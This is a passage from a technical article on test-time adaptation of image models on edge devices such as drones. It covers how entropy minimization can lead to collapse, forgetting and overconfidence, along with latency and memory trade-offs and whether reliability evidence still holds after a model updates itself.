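Here $\Delta_k$ is the change from device $k$, which trained on $n_k$ of the fleet's $n$ examples. The images stay on the devices, but drift on some devices affects the model that all of them receive. If 90 of 100 drones spend a month in snow and all collect equally many images, the changes from the drones in snow get 90% of the weight in the average, and the ten drones in the desert receive a different model even though their surroundings haven't changed. Averaging dilutes the mistakes of a single faulty drone, but it offers little protection when the whole fleet trains on its own predictions in the same fog, because their errors then push the model in the same direction.

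### One step of entropy minimization

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In one step of Tent, the model predicts classes for a batch of images, then the software computes the average entropy of those predictions and adjusts each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower it. The new values apply from the next batch.

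Suppose a drone's detector classifies images as "clear" or "obstacle" and receives four foggy images, two of which contain an obstacle. It assigns "clear" a probability of 30% for the image whose obstacle is still visible and 70% for the other three, including the one whose obstacle is almost hidden by the fog. It therefore classifies three of the four images correctly.

To keep the arithmetic short, let adaptation move only one parameter, a shift $b$ that the model adds to every image's score. The score $z$ is the log-odds of "clear", so it is $+0.85$ for three images and $-0.85$ for the visible obstacle. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the average entropy is

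$$b \leftarrow b + \frac{\eta}{4}\sum_i z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of "clear". Three images each push $b$ up by 0.178 and the visible obstacle pulls it down by 0.178, so with $\eta = 1$ the shift rises by 0.089. The correct labels appear nowhere in the formula. The hidden obstacle therefore counts as evidence for "clear", just like the images that are clear.

| Steps taken | "Clear" for the hidden obstacle | "Clear" for the visible obstacle | Correct answers |
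|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 72% | 32% | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 80% | 43% | 3 of 4 |
| 7 | 85% | 51% | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 63% | 2 of 4 |

By the seventh step the model also misses an obstacle it used to recognise, and from then on every image moves it towards answering "clear". Real updates are much smaller. At the step size Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet, 0.00025, the same change would take about 26,000 batches.

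The example doesn't show why the method works. A real network has thousands of scales and shifts, which can move groups of images apart as well as move them all in the same direction. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed from the adaptation data every image that the model initially classified correctly. Tent still improved accuracy on other images by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they removed nothing. They attribute this to entropy minimization gathering similar images into tighter groups, which helps as long as each group lies near the training images of the right class. After many steps, the groups are still tight but have moved away from the training images, and accuracy falls.

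### Collapse

Collapse is the final stage of that decline, when the model gives every input the same answer or one of a few answers. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital, then adapted it to two others. About half the images at each new hospital showed a tumour.

| | Tumour predictions before adaptation | After adaptation |
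|---|---|---|
| First new hospital | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Second new hospital | 15.0% | 0.0% |

The same method almost corrected a moderate bias but made a severe one worse, until the detector never found a tumour. The bias of 15% was environment drift, because the model had not yet changed. The fall from 15% to zero was learning drift. Nielen and colleagues found the same pattern with heavy fog on ImageNet-C: the model labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards.

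Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, proved part of this for models that match images with text. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike. If they become alike enough, every image in a batch has the same top class. From that point the average probability $\bar p$ of the class obeys

$$\bar p \ge e^{-L}$$

where $L$ is the average entropy that the method is minimizing. An entropy of 0.1 forces the share to at least 90%, and 0.01 forces it to 99%, so the better the method achieves its goal, the more complete the collapse. The proof needs all images to agree on the top class first. In the drone example that happens at the seventh step.

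### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting can happen without collapse. For example, a model that has adapted to night flying may do worse the next morning than it did before adapting. *AcTTA* (2026) attributes this to updates that accumulate with no way to reverse them, so the damage appears when conditions again resemble the training data. A frozen model cannot fail this way because it always gives the same answer to the same image.

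*SloMo-Fast* (2025) tracked several methods' accuracy on the original conditions as they adapted to a sequence of new ones. Tent's accuracy fell progressively, as did that of CoTTA and ROID, two methods designed for continual use. But adaptation does not always cause forgetting. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, a robot adapted to increasingly severe disturbances, and its performance on undisturbed flat ground recovered as soon as the disturbances stopped. The robot's critic scores actions by their expected results, which is a better guide than confidence.

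### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Entropy minimization raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10-C with a single type of noise, and calibration error tripled as Tent adapted. Since the noise stayed the same, the increase was learning drift. In the same paper, a frozen model's calibration error also varied widely across 15 types of corruption, purely because of environment drift.

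*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) found that calibration worsened most where adaptation had lowered the entropy most. Adapted models can be either overconfident or underconfident. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, ran Tent on two networks in artificial fog. One stayed overconfident throughout, while the other's confidence stayed below its accuracy. An engineer therefore can't correct for Tent by subtracting a fixed amount from every reported confidence.

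### Feedback

A device's actions influence what its sensors record next, so an adapting model can bias the data it later learns from. For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a sunny path or a shaded one. On a wet afternoon, its model mistakes reflections on the shaded path for obstacles, so the robot takes the sunny path, and all its later updates use images from there. Its recognition of the shaded path may then get worse, making the robot even less likely to return. A robot with a frozen model would also avoid the shaded path that afternoon, but it would return once the ground had dried.

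Running old and new versions of the model on last month's recordings would reveal the learning drift only if the recordings included the shaded path. A cleaner test would be to have two identical robots adapt, one choosing its own route and the other following a fixed route, and then compare them on images of both paths. The usual benchmarks for test-time adaptation cannot show this failure because they present the same images in the same order regardless of the model's outputs.

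### Three days of images

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test how models adapt over long periods. Each run contains 7.5 million images, in which one corruption fades as another grows while the difficulty for a frozen model stays constant. At 30 images a second, a run would last almost three days, compared with about seven hours for an older benchmark that strings together the corruptions of ImageNet-C.

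The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream, in per cent, for the same type of network.

| Method | Older benchmark | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (entropy minimization on selected images) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
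| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with a full reset every 1,000 batches) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is the most worrying case because it showed no sign of trouble on the older benchmark. An engineer who stopped testing after seven hours would have approved a method that later became almost useless. Recomputing the statistics never performed worse than the frozen model, probably because errors can't build up when each batch's statistics replace the last batch's.

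Short tests can be even more misleading. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested Tent and two other methods for 256 batches without a reset and found no collapse, but a CCC run has about 117,000 batches.

Adding a teacher model mostly delays the loss of accuracy. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times. They used a teacher whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's, and a loss that rewarded agreement between the two. Accuracy was 27.3% on a single pass, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. It began to decline after the second pass and averaged 7.9% over all 20.

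The averaging causes this. After each batch, the teacher's new weights are $\beta$ times its old weights plus $1 - \beta$ times the student's, where $\beta$ is typically 0.999. After $n$ batches the original model's share of the teacher is $\beta^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, which were trained on the teacher's predictions, including its mistakes. A slower average, with $\beta = 0.9999$, did better than a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but far worse over 100.

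A claim that a method has built-in protection against collapse is also weak evidence that it will avoid collapse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists a loss called COME among the safeguards. But when Lim, Hwang and Lee added COME to the adaptation method ETA in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), accuracy on the easy level of the CCC benchmark fell from 43.2% to 6.3%.

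### Remedies and their costs

**Resets.** Restoring the original weights every 1,000 batches limits how long errors can accumulate, to about 36 minutes at 30 images a second. It also erases everything useful the model has learned, so accuracy drops after each reset. Lim and colleagues tested this on four severe corruptions repeated 20 times. With periodic resets, the ROID method scored 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last, so it barely improved.

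An alternative to periodic resets is to reset only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and then to restore mainly the layers nearest the output. With this method, accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last. On the hard level of CCC it reached 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets. Periodic resets still have an advantage for verification, because they keep the model within 1,000 updates of the one that engineers tested. With partial resets, some layers may go a very long time without returning to their original state.

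**A fixed teacher.** Sójka and colleagues stopped updating the teacher altogether, which raised the average in their experiment from 7.9% to 31.3%. The student can still improve on the teacher but cannot move far from it. However, fixing the teacher lowered CoTTA, which had performed well over the 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, from 52.8% to 35.4%.

**Filtering and reweighting.** Many methods skip uncertain images, which Nielen and colleagues consider wasteful where images are scarce, as in medicine. Skipping them also fails to remove confident errors. In the drone example, all four answers are equally confident, so no confidence threshold can separate the hidden obstacle from the rest. Kim and colleagues instead make small random changes to the final layer and give less weight to predictions that change. They concede that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

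Nielen and colleagues weight each image by the inverse of how often the model predicts its class. In the drone example, the three "clear" predictions together then count as much as the single "obstacle" prediction, so the pushes cancel and the shift stays at zero. The model still misses the hidden obstacle, but the error no longer spreads. This method assumes that the classes are about equally common. If 99 of a drone's 100 images show clear air, one false alarm would weigh as much as 99 correct predictions. Kang and Guo estimate the mix of classes from the start of the stream and then hold it fixed. This suits a drone better until the mix changes, for example when the drone flies from open fields into a wood.

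**Replay.** The device stores some earlier examples and mixes them into each update to help the model retain what it has learned. This takes memory, and stored camera images may be private. Labelled training images from the manufacturer are reliable examples to replay, but many manufacturers won't want to ship their data. If the device stores its own images, the labels are the model's predictions, so replay can reinforce old mistakes. PeTTA, which combines a class-balanced memory with several other safeguards, scored 83.7% on 20 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C in Sójka and colleagues' tests, compared with 56.5% for the frozen model. On CCC it scored 13.4%, below the frozen model's 16.8%. These results don't separate the memory's contribution from that of the other safeguards.

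**Stateless adaptation.** *LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapts to each image separately. It blends the stored normalization statistics with the image's own, classifies the image, and then restores the stored values. No changes carry over to the next image, so errors can't accumulate and the model can't forget its earlier training.

LeanTTA also cannot learn from experience. When conditions changed gradually on ImageNet-C, it scored 37.1%, compared with 34.5% without adaptation and 46.7% for EATA with batches of 64. When images arrived one at a time, as they do from a drone's camera, LeanTTA's score was unchanged, but EATA's fell to nearly zero because a single image gives a very noisy estimate of the statistics and of which way to adjust the weights. Since LeanTTA's answer depends only on the current image, tests run before release still apply a year later. For an obstacle detector,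 this consistency is probably worth the lost accuracy.

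## What does adaptation do to response times and memory?

An edge device usually adapts its model on the same processor that runs it, so an update takes time that the device could have spent on the next image. The updates fit into the gaps when images arrive slowly, but when images arrive almost as fast as the device can process them, it has to skip some or answer late. The adapted model can then give fewer correct answers than the frozen one, even though it is much more accurate on the images it processes.

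### Delaying this answer or the next one

Some of the extra work delays the current answer. For example, a device that recomputes normalization statistics must do so before classifying an image. Tent adjusts the weights only after answering, so it mainly delays the next batch.

*Tempora*, a framework for testing adaptation under time limits, reports response and update times for batches of 64 images on a desktop GPU. The frozen model took 39 ms per batch. Tent took 41 ms to return its predictions, then another 56 ms to update. The update took 119 ms with CMF, a more elaborate method that also pulls the weights back towards their original values.

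Adaptation can make the drone's obstacle detector from the scheduling example miss its deadline. The detector needs 60 ms of processor time for an image every 100 ms, and a control task interrupts it for 5 ms every 20 ms. Suppose each answer triggers an update that needs 82 ms of processor time, the same proportion as Tent's. The first answer still arrives after 80 ms, but the update then runs until 192 ms, so the second image, taken at 100 ms, has to wait. The detector finishes that image at 272 ms, 172 ms after the camera took it. It never processes the image from 200 ms, because a newer one has replaced it by the time the second update ends.

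An engineer who starts the clock when the detector picks up an image would measure 80 ms both times.

### The break-even rule

For hard deadlines, *Tempora* simulates batches that arrive at fixed intervals. The device can hold one waiting batch, and loses it if a newer one arrives before processing starts. Suppose $N$ batches arrive, the device serves the set $Q$, and its accuracy on batch $i$ is $a_i$. Lost batches score zero, so the utility is

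$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in Q} a_i = \frac{|Q|}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} a_i = \alpha\,\bar a_{served}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches served and $\bar a_{served}$ the accuracy on those batches. A frozen model that keeps up with the stream has $\alpha = 1$, so its utility is simply its accuracy $a_0$. Adaptation therefore pays only if

$$\bar a_{served} > \frac{a_0}{\alpha}$$

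If a frozen model scores 18% on corrupted images and adaptation halves the number of batches served, the adapted model must score over 36% on the batches it serves to classify more images correctly overall. That is achievable, since Tent, ETA and CMF all scored over 40% on the batches they served. But if the frozen model scores 60%, the adapted model would need more than 120%, which is impossible. To beat that frozen model, a perfect adapted model would have to serve more than 60% of the batches, and one with 80% accuracy would have to serve more than 75%.

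*Tempora* reports a test on a Raspberry Pi 5 in which batches arrived as fast as the frozen model could process them. The frozen model scored 61.3%. Tent reached 78.9% on the batches it served, but it served only 30.4% of them, so its utility was 24.0%. Recomputing the normalization statistics let the device keep up with every batch and scored 77.2%.

The rule can also be written in terms of speed. When a device can't keep up, the share of batches it serves is roughly the interval between batches divided by the processing time per batch. So when batches arrive as fast as the frozen model can process them, adaptation must increase accuracy by a larger factor than processing time to beat the frozen model. On the desktop GPU, Tent took 2.43 times as long and raised accuracy 2.2-fold, so it did worse than the frozen model. ETA did slightly better than the frozen model because it took 2.45 times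 as long but raised accuracy 2.5-fold.

All this assumes that a skipped image is worth nothing. If a frozen copy of the model answers whenever the adapting one is busy, adaptation helps if it improves accuracy at all. But the copy needs its own memory and processor time, which small devices often lack. The measure also gives wrong and missing answers the same score. For the drone, a model that confidently reports a clear path when a pole is ahead is worse than one that gives no answer, because software can respond to a missing answer by slowing the drone down.

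### Results under time limits

The table gives results from *Tempora* as percentages, averaged over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. At full load, batches arrive as fast as the frozen model can process them, and at quarter load they arrive at a quarter of that rate.

| Method | Accuracy, no time limit | Batches served, full load | Accuracy on those batches | Utility, full load | Utility, quarter load |
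|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.2 | 100 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 100 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.7 | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 | 42.9 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 41.0 | 45.6 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 25.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 48.9 |

Not every application has a hard deadline. For a person waiting at a screen, a late answer still has some value, and *Tempora* multiplies its accuracy by

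$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the frozen model's processing time, $d$ the extra wait beyond it, and $T$ the total wait at which an answer loses half its value. With Tent, a user who sends the next batch as soon as an answer arrives waits 97 ms, because Tent must first finish the previous update. If $T$ is 50 ms, the answer keeps 15% of its value, which discounts Tent's accuracy from 42.9% to 6.5%. If $T$ is one second, the discounted accuracy is 40.5%.

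Other devices have a fixed total budget, such as a drone that can use only part of its battery for adaptation. In this test, the model adapts until the budget runs out and then stays frozen. Given one extra second for a stream of 781 batches, Tent adapted on the first 18, and its accuracy on the rest was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The implementation discards the normalization statistics stored in training, and 18 batches were too few to replace them. ETA failed in the same way, but its accuracy on one type of noise rose from 0.5% to 22.7% when it kept the stored statistics.

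*Tempora* combines 16 time limits of these kinds with the 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 evaluations. Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it lost 211 of the 240 evaluations, by an average of 15 percentage points, and in 79 it did worse than the frozen model. ETA won most often, 103 times, but did worse than the frozen model 57 times. NEO never did, although its gains were small. For a safety-related device, never doing worse than the frozen model probably matters more than the number of wins.

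These evaluations ran on a desktop GPU and used measured processing times to simulate the arrival of images. They also reset the model before each corruption, so they don't measure the slow collapse that long streams can cause.

### Memory

To train weights, a device has to store intermediate results from the network's layers for every image in the batch until it has calculated how to change the weights, so the memory needed grows quickly with batch size. During ordinary prediction, the device can discard most of these results as it goes.

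Ma and colleagues measured how much memory adaptation needs on ResNet-50, a common image network. With 16 images per batch, the frozen model needed 358 MB and EATA-C, a later version of EATA, needed 1,728 MB. RoTTA, which stores past images and trains on them, needed 11.3 GB, more than the 8 GB on their Jetson Orin Nano. Smaller batches save memory but make many methods far less accurate. ROID's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 37.8% with 64 images per batch to 0.4% with one.

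The paper's own system, EmbodiTTA, recomputes the normalization statistics on larger batches without training, then trains the scales and shifts one image at a time. It needed 414 MB of memory and scored 33.8%, while the frozen model needed 242 MB and scored 26.9%.

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) measured much smaller increases in memory use on real devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, peak memory rose by 8% with SHOT, which trains on pseudo-labels, and by 5% with T3A, which adjusts only the final layer. These increases are modest next to the nearly fivefold increase for EATA-C, although they call the memory use of most methods significant. The difference probably comes from the smaller network and images in most of their tests. SAR, a method designed to make entropy minimization more stable, used the most processor capacity. They did not measure response times, so an engineer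 can't judge from their results whether any of these methods would keep up with a camera.

LeanTTA, the stateless method of Dong and colleagues, adds almost no memory because it never trains. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W it needed 11.2 MB, the same as the unadapted 8-bit model. Tent needed 101 MB with 64 images per batch, but much of the difference comes from LeanTTA storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32.

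LeanTTA slows inference. Engineers often speed up a frozen network by merging each normalization layer into the layer before it, but a merged layer no longer exposes the statistics that LeanTTA adjusts. The fully merged network took 65 ms per image and scored 75.7% on CIFAR-10-C. With only the deeper half merged and the rest adapting, it took 118 ms and scored 78.7%. If images arrive every 65 ms, the adapting network can process only about 55% of them, and it would need an impossible 137% accuracy to classify as many correctly as the merged network. If they arrive every 150 ms, it can process them all and keep the three-point gain.

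### Why separate tests are not enough

Tent could pass both an accuracy test and a latency test and still be the wrong choice, because at full load it gives fewer correct answers than the frozen model. An accuracy test that waits for each update would show 42.9% accuracy for Tent and 18.2% for the frozen model. A latency test that times each answer from the start of processing would show a delay of only about 2 ms.

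An answer from a live system usually has to be both correct and on time. If 80% of answers are correct and 80% are on time, between 60% and 80% are both. When the model adapts, that range is reliable only if both figures come from the same run, because delays determine which images the model learns from. Tent's accuracy on the batches it served at full load was 40.3%, not 42.9%.

Engineers therefore need to replay a labelled stream at its real speed on the target device, with adaptation running, and check that every image gets a correct answer on time. They need to count skipped images as failures and measure response time from when the camera takes the image. Such tests seem to be rare. *ASTRA* (2026), which covers systems that adjust video settings such as resolution and frame rate while running, notes that researchers evaluate them on recorded video rather than in complete real-time systems.

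Even the hard-deadline measure in *Tempora* is too lenient for the drone, because it counts a batch as served after it has waited for most of an interval. At full load, this waiting raised Tent's average response time from 41 to 61 ms. If the device cannot hold a waiting batch, it has to start each batch on arrival or lose it. Recomputing the normalization statistics takes only 3% longer than the interval between batches, but this cut the share of batches served from 97% to 50%. Utility fell to 15.9%, below the frozen model's.

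Memory use peaks during an update, so a test that doesn't include an update will miss the peak. If a device adapts only when conditions change, its first update may come months after release.

### Adapting in spare time

One option is to give updates the lowest priority, so that they run only when the processor is otherwise idle. In the drone example, the detector and the control task leave 15 ms free in every 100 ms. An 82 ms update then finishes in the sixth period, and every answer still arrives within 80 ms. This works only if the processor can interrupt an update at any moment, which a GPU can't do once a computation has started. The detector also has to use the old weights until the new ones are complete. And because the processor is never idle, the chip runs hotter, which may slow the detector beyond the 75 ms its schedule allows.

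Danilowski and colleagues argue for updating the model less often. The device stores images, adapts when it has resources to spare, and runs a frozen model between updates. A drone, for example, could adapt overnight on the charger and run a frozen model in flight. Engineers would then have time to check each update before the drone uses it.

Adapting overnight from stored images often leaves the model out of date. A drone that spends Monday in fog adapts on Monday night and may meet bright sun on Tuesday. If Monday had both fog and sun, the stored images are a mixture, and in Danilowski and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, no method clearly improved a model when the images came from several kinds of corruption. SHOT often made it worse. The device also needs enough images. With 512 or fewer, Tent and SAR gave no improvement on one of the networks tested. With 128 images, SHOT reached 45%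 accuracy when tested on those same images, but only 37% on a larger set from the same conditions. The result on the larger set is the better guide to how the frozen model will perform.

Ma and colleagues' system adapts only when the model's average uncertainty rises sharply. Their experiments suggest that most continuous updates achieve very little. On a stream of 150,000 images with 15 corruptions, a simplified version of the system that adapted throughout scored 78.2%. Adapting on only the first 128 images of each corruption scored 77.8%, and letting the device detect the changes itself scored 77.0%.

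In tests with the corruptions in random order, the full system took an average of 459 images to detect a change. Each corruption lasted 10,000 images, so the model was out of date less than 5% of the time. If conditions changed every 1,000 images, it would be out of date almost half the time.

The average speed also doesn't show that adapting takes a long burst of work. The system took 47 s for 1,000 images and 239 s for 10,000, which implies about 21 ms per image plus a fixed 26 s for adapting. A camera that takes 30 images a second would deliver about 780 during those 26 s, far more than the device could process while adapting. If the device instead adapted only in the 12 ms left after each image, it would need about 15 s to detect the change and another 70 s to update the model. The drone would meet its deadlines throughout those 85 s, but at 10 m/s it would fly about 850 m with an outdated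 model.

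## How much testing is enough, and does the evidence survive an update?

Failure-free testing can only show that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of hours tested. To show a rate below one failure per 100 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure. After an update, the count usually restarts from zero because the earlier hours came from a model that is no longer running. Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they have good reason to believe that the update did no harm, but they rarely have such a reason when a model retrains itself on unlabelled images.

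### The rule of three

Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ failure-free hours, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies

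$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$.

The rule also works for separate trials. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone dodged the ball 59 times out of 59, so if all the trials count equally, it could still fail in about 5% of such encounters. The trials have to be independent, though, so a drone that films one pole for two seconds at 30 images a second has passed one test rather than 60.

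A target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour requires $3\times10^8$ hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly two hours a day would take about 410 years to fly that many hours.

A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that after seeing a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure.

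Finding and fixing faults also takes longer as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose faults engineers repaired as they appeared. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

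### What the targets cover

The $10^{-8}$ per hour figure comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, where it applies to the strictest level, ASIL D. It limits random hardware failures, such as a worn-out memory cell (see the outline of the standard's hardware part, ISO 2018). The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) notes that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, both exclude systematic failures from these calculations. Systematic failures come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same circumstances do. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic.

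*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists $10^{-8}$ as the hourly failure probability for ASIL D without saying that it is a hardware limit. A chip could easily meet this limit while running a detector that cannot recognise glass doors.

Some standards apply such numbers to software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from an advisory annex of IEC 61508 that gives a target of $3\times10^8$ failure-free hours for the standard's second-highest safety level and ten times as many for the highest. By contrast, the aviation software standard DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate.

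Daniels and Tudor think failure rates are mostly misleading for software. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini reply, in effect, that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat every other risk numerically.

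A failure rate makes reasonable sense for a frozen detector. It is roughly how often difficult objects appear multiplied by how often the model misses them, and it stays constant as long as the surroundings do. But Daniels and Tudor's other main objection, that a program's stored state changes its chance of failing, applies fully to an adapting model. They describe a counter that works 65,535 times and then overflows. The adaptation method ETA failed in much the same way. It did well on a seven-hour benchmark but became almost useless on a three-day one.

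### Hours from an earlier model

Daniels and Tudor state that a reliability claim holds only for the tested version on the tested hardware, and that any change restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the old data. The table applies this rule to the fleet of 1,000 drones, assuming that none ever fails.

| Updates | Hours per version | 95% bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One release a year | 730,000 | 0.000004 |
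| One release a month | 60,000 | 0.00005 |
| Each drone retrains itself every night | 2 | 1.5 |

With nightly retraining, every drone has its own model, so the fleet's hours can no longer be combined as evidence about a single model. The resulting bound on the failure rate, 1.5 failures an hour, is useless.

A change in the surroundings can also invalidate earlier hours of testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that every reliability claim name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that trigger a reassessment. Under that recommendation, a drone that retrains every night would need a reassessment after each retraining.

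Testers can instead treat the model and its adaptation rule as one system and count the hours of both together. This requires the failure rate to stay constant as updates accumulate, but for most methods it did not stay constant on long streams. Periodic resets help because each stretch between them repeats the same experiment. If the drone restores its original weights every 36 minutes, testers can count stretches instead of hours. One failure-free day of the fleet contains about 3,300 stretches, so at most about 1 in 1,100 would end in failure. However, if all the drones flew in the same sunshine that day, the stretches were not independent, and the bound does not cover fog.

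### Carrying evidence across a change

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors reuse old evidence without overstating what they know. They state a few beliefs that the evidence supports. They then consider every probability distribution consistent with those beliefs and take the lowest confidence that any of them gives after testing.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000. They find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and they leave updates to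 future work.

The exchange rate is poor because a sceptic can hold all three beliefs and still learn little from winter. For example:

| Probability before testing | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |

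After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, this sceptic is 83% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that to 85%, but adding 20,000 instead lowers it to 53%. The confidence falls because so many failure-free winter scenarios suggest that the car is perfect in winter, and this sceptic believes that a car that is perfect in winter is unreliable in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a guaranteed confidence of about 90% after 1,000 winter scenarios. That looks too high, because the sceptic's beliefs meet all their stated conditions and give only 85%.

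Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, had already found that more good evidence can reduce confidence. Their remedy is a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement: however reliable the old system was, the new one is no worse, with probability $\phi$. This rules out the sceptic above. With unlimited failure-free experience of the old system and $n_B$ failure-free trials of the new one, the confidence is at least

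$$\frac{\phi(1-\epsilon)^{n_B}}{\phi(1-\epsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\phi)(1-p_r)^{n_B}}$$

Here $p_r$ is the failure probability to rule out, and $\epsilon$ is a lower failure probability that the assessor already believes likely. Immediately after the update, $n_B$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\phi$, the assessor's confidence in the update. A perfect record from before the update, however long, therefore guarantees no more confidence in the new system than $\phi$.

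With the numbers from the car example, reaching 95% confidence takes about 3,000 new trials by the rule of three, 1,730 with the prior belief about the new system, and 830 with unlimited old experience as well. So the old experience roughly halves the number of trials still needed, if the assumption holds.

It holds best when engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action, because the new system can then fail only where the old one would have failed. On a small board, this also requires the monitor to leave the detector enough processor time to meet its deadlines. Retraining gives no such assurance, because new weights can introduce errors on some images while correcting them on others. To justify a value of $\phi$, engineers would need either a proof about the update itself or a record of how often past updates did harm, which a device without labels cannot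 compile alone.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose the old system fails with known probability $p_A$ and the assessor believes with confidence $c$ that the new one is no worse. Before any testing of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as

$$1 - (1-p_A)\,c$$

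With $c$ at 99%, this is at least 1%, even if the old system never failed. The worst case is a new system that fails every time. The tumour detector that collapsed during adaptation missed every tumour at one hospital, so the worst case is relevant to systems that adapt, even if it may seem too pessimistic for ordinary software.

Manufacturers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a system's use only as evidence of safe operation accumulates. This approach suits a monthly release shared across devices, but not drones that each train their own model.

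### Finding failures with fewer runs

Simulation allows far more testing than real operation. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. However, simulated miles bound the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulator contains no glass doors, testing in it cannot reveal that the car fails to detect them.

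Rare-event sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. In importance sampling, the tester draws $n$ scenarios $x_i$ from an artificial distribution $q$ instead of the real one $p$, and weights each failure by the ratio of the two:

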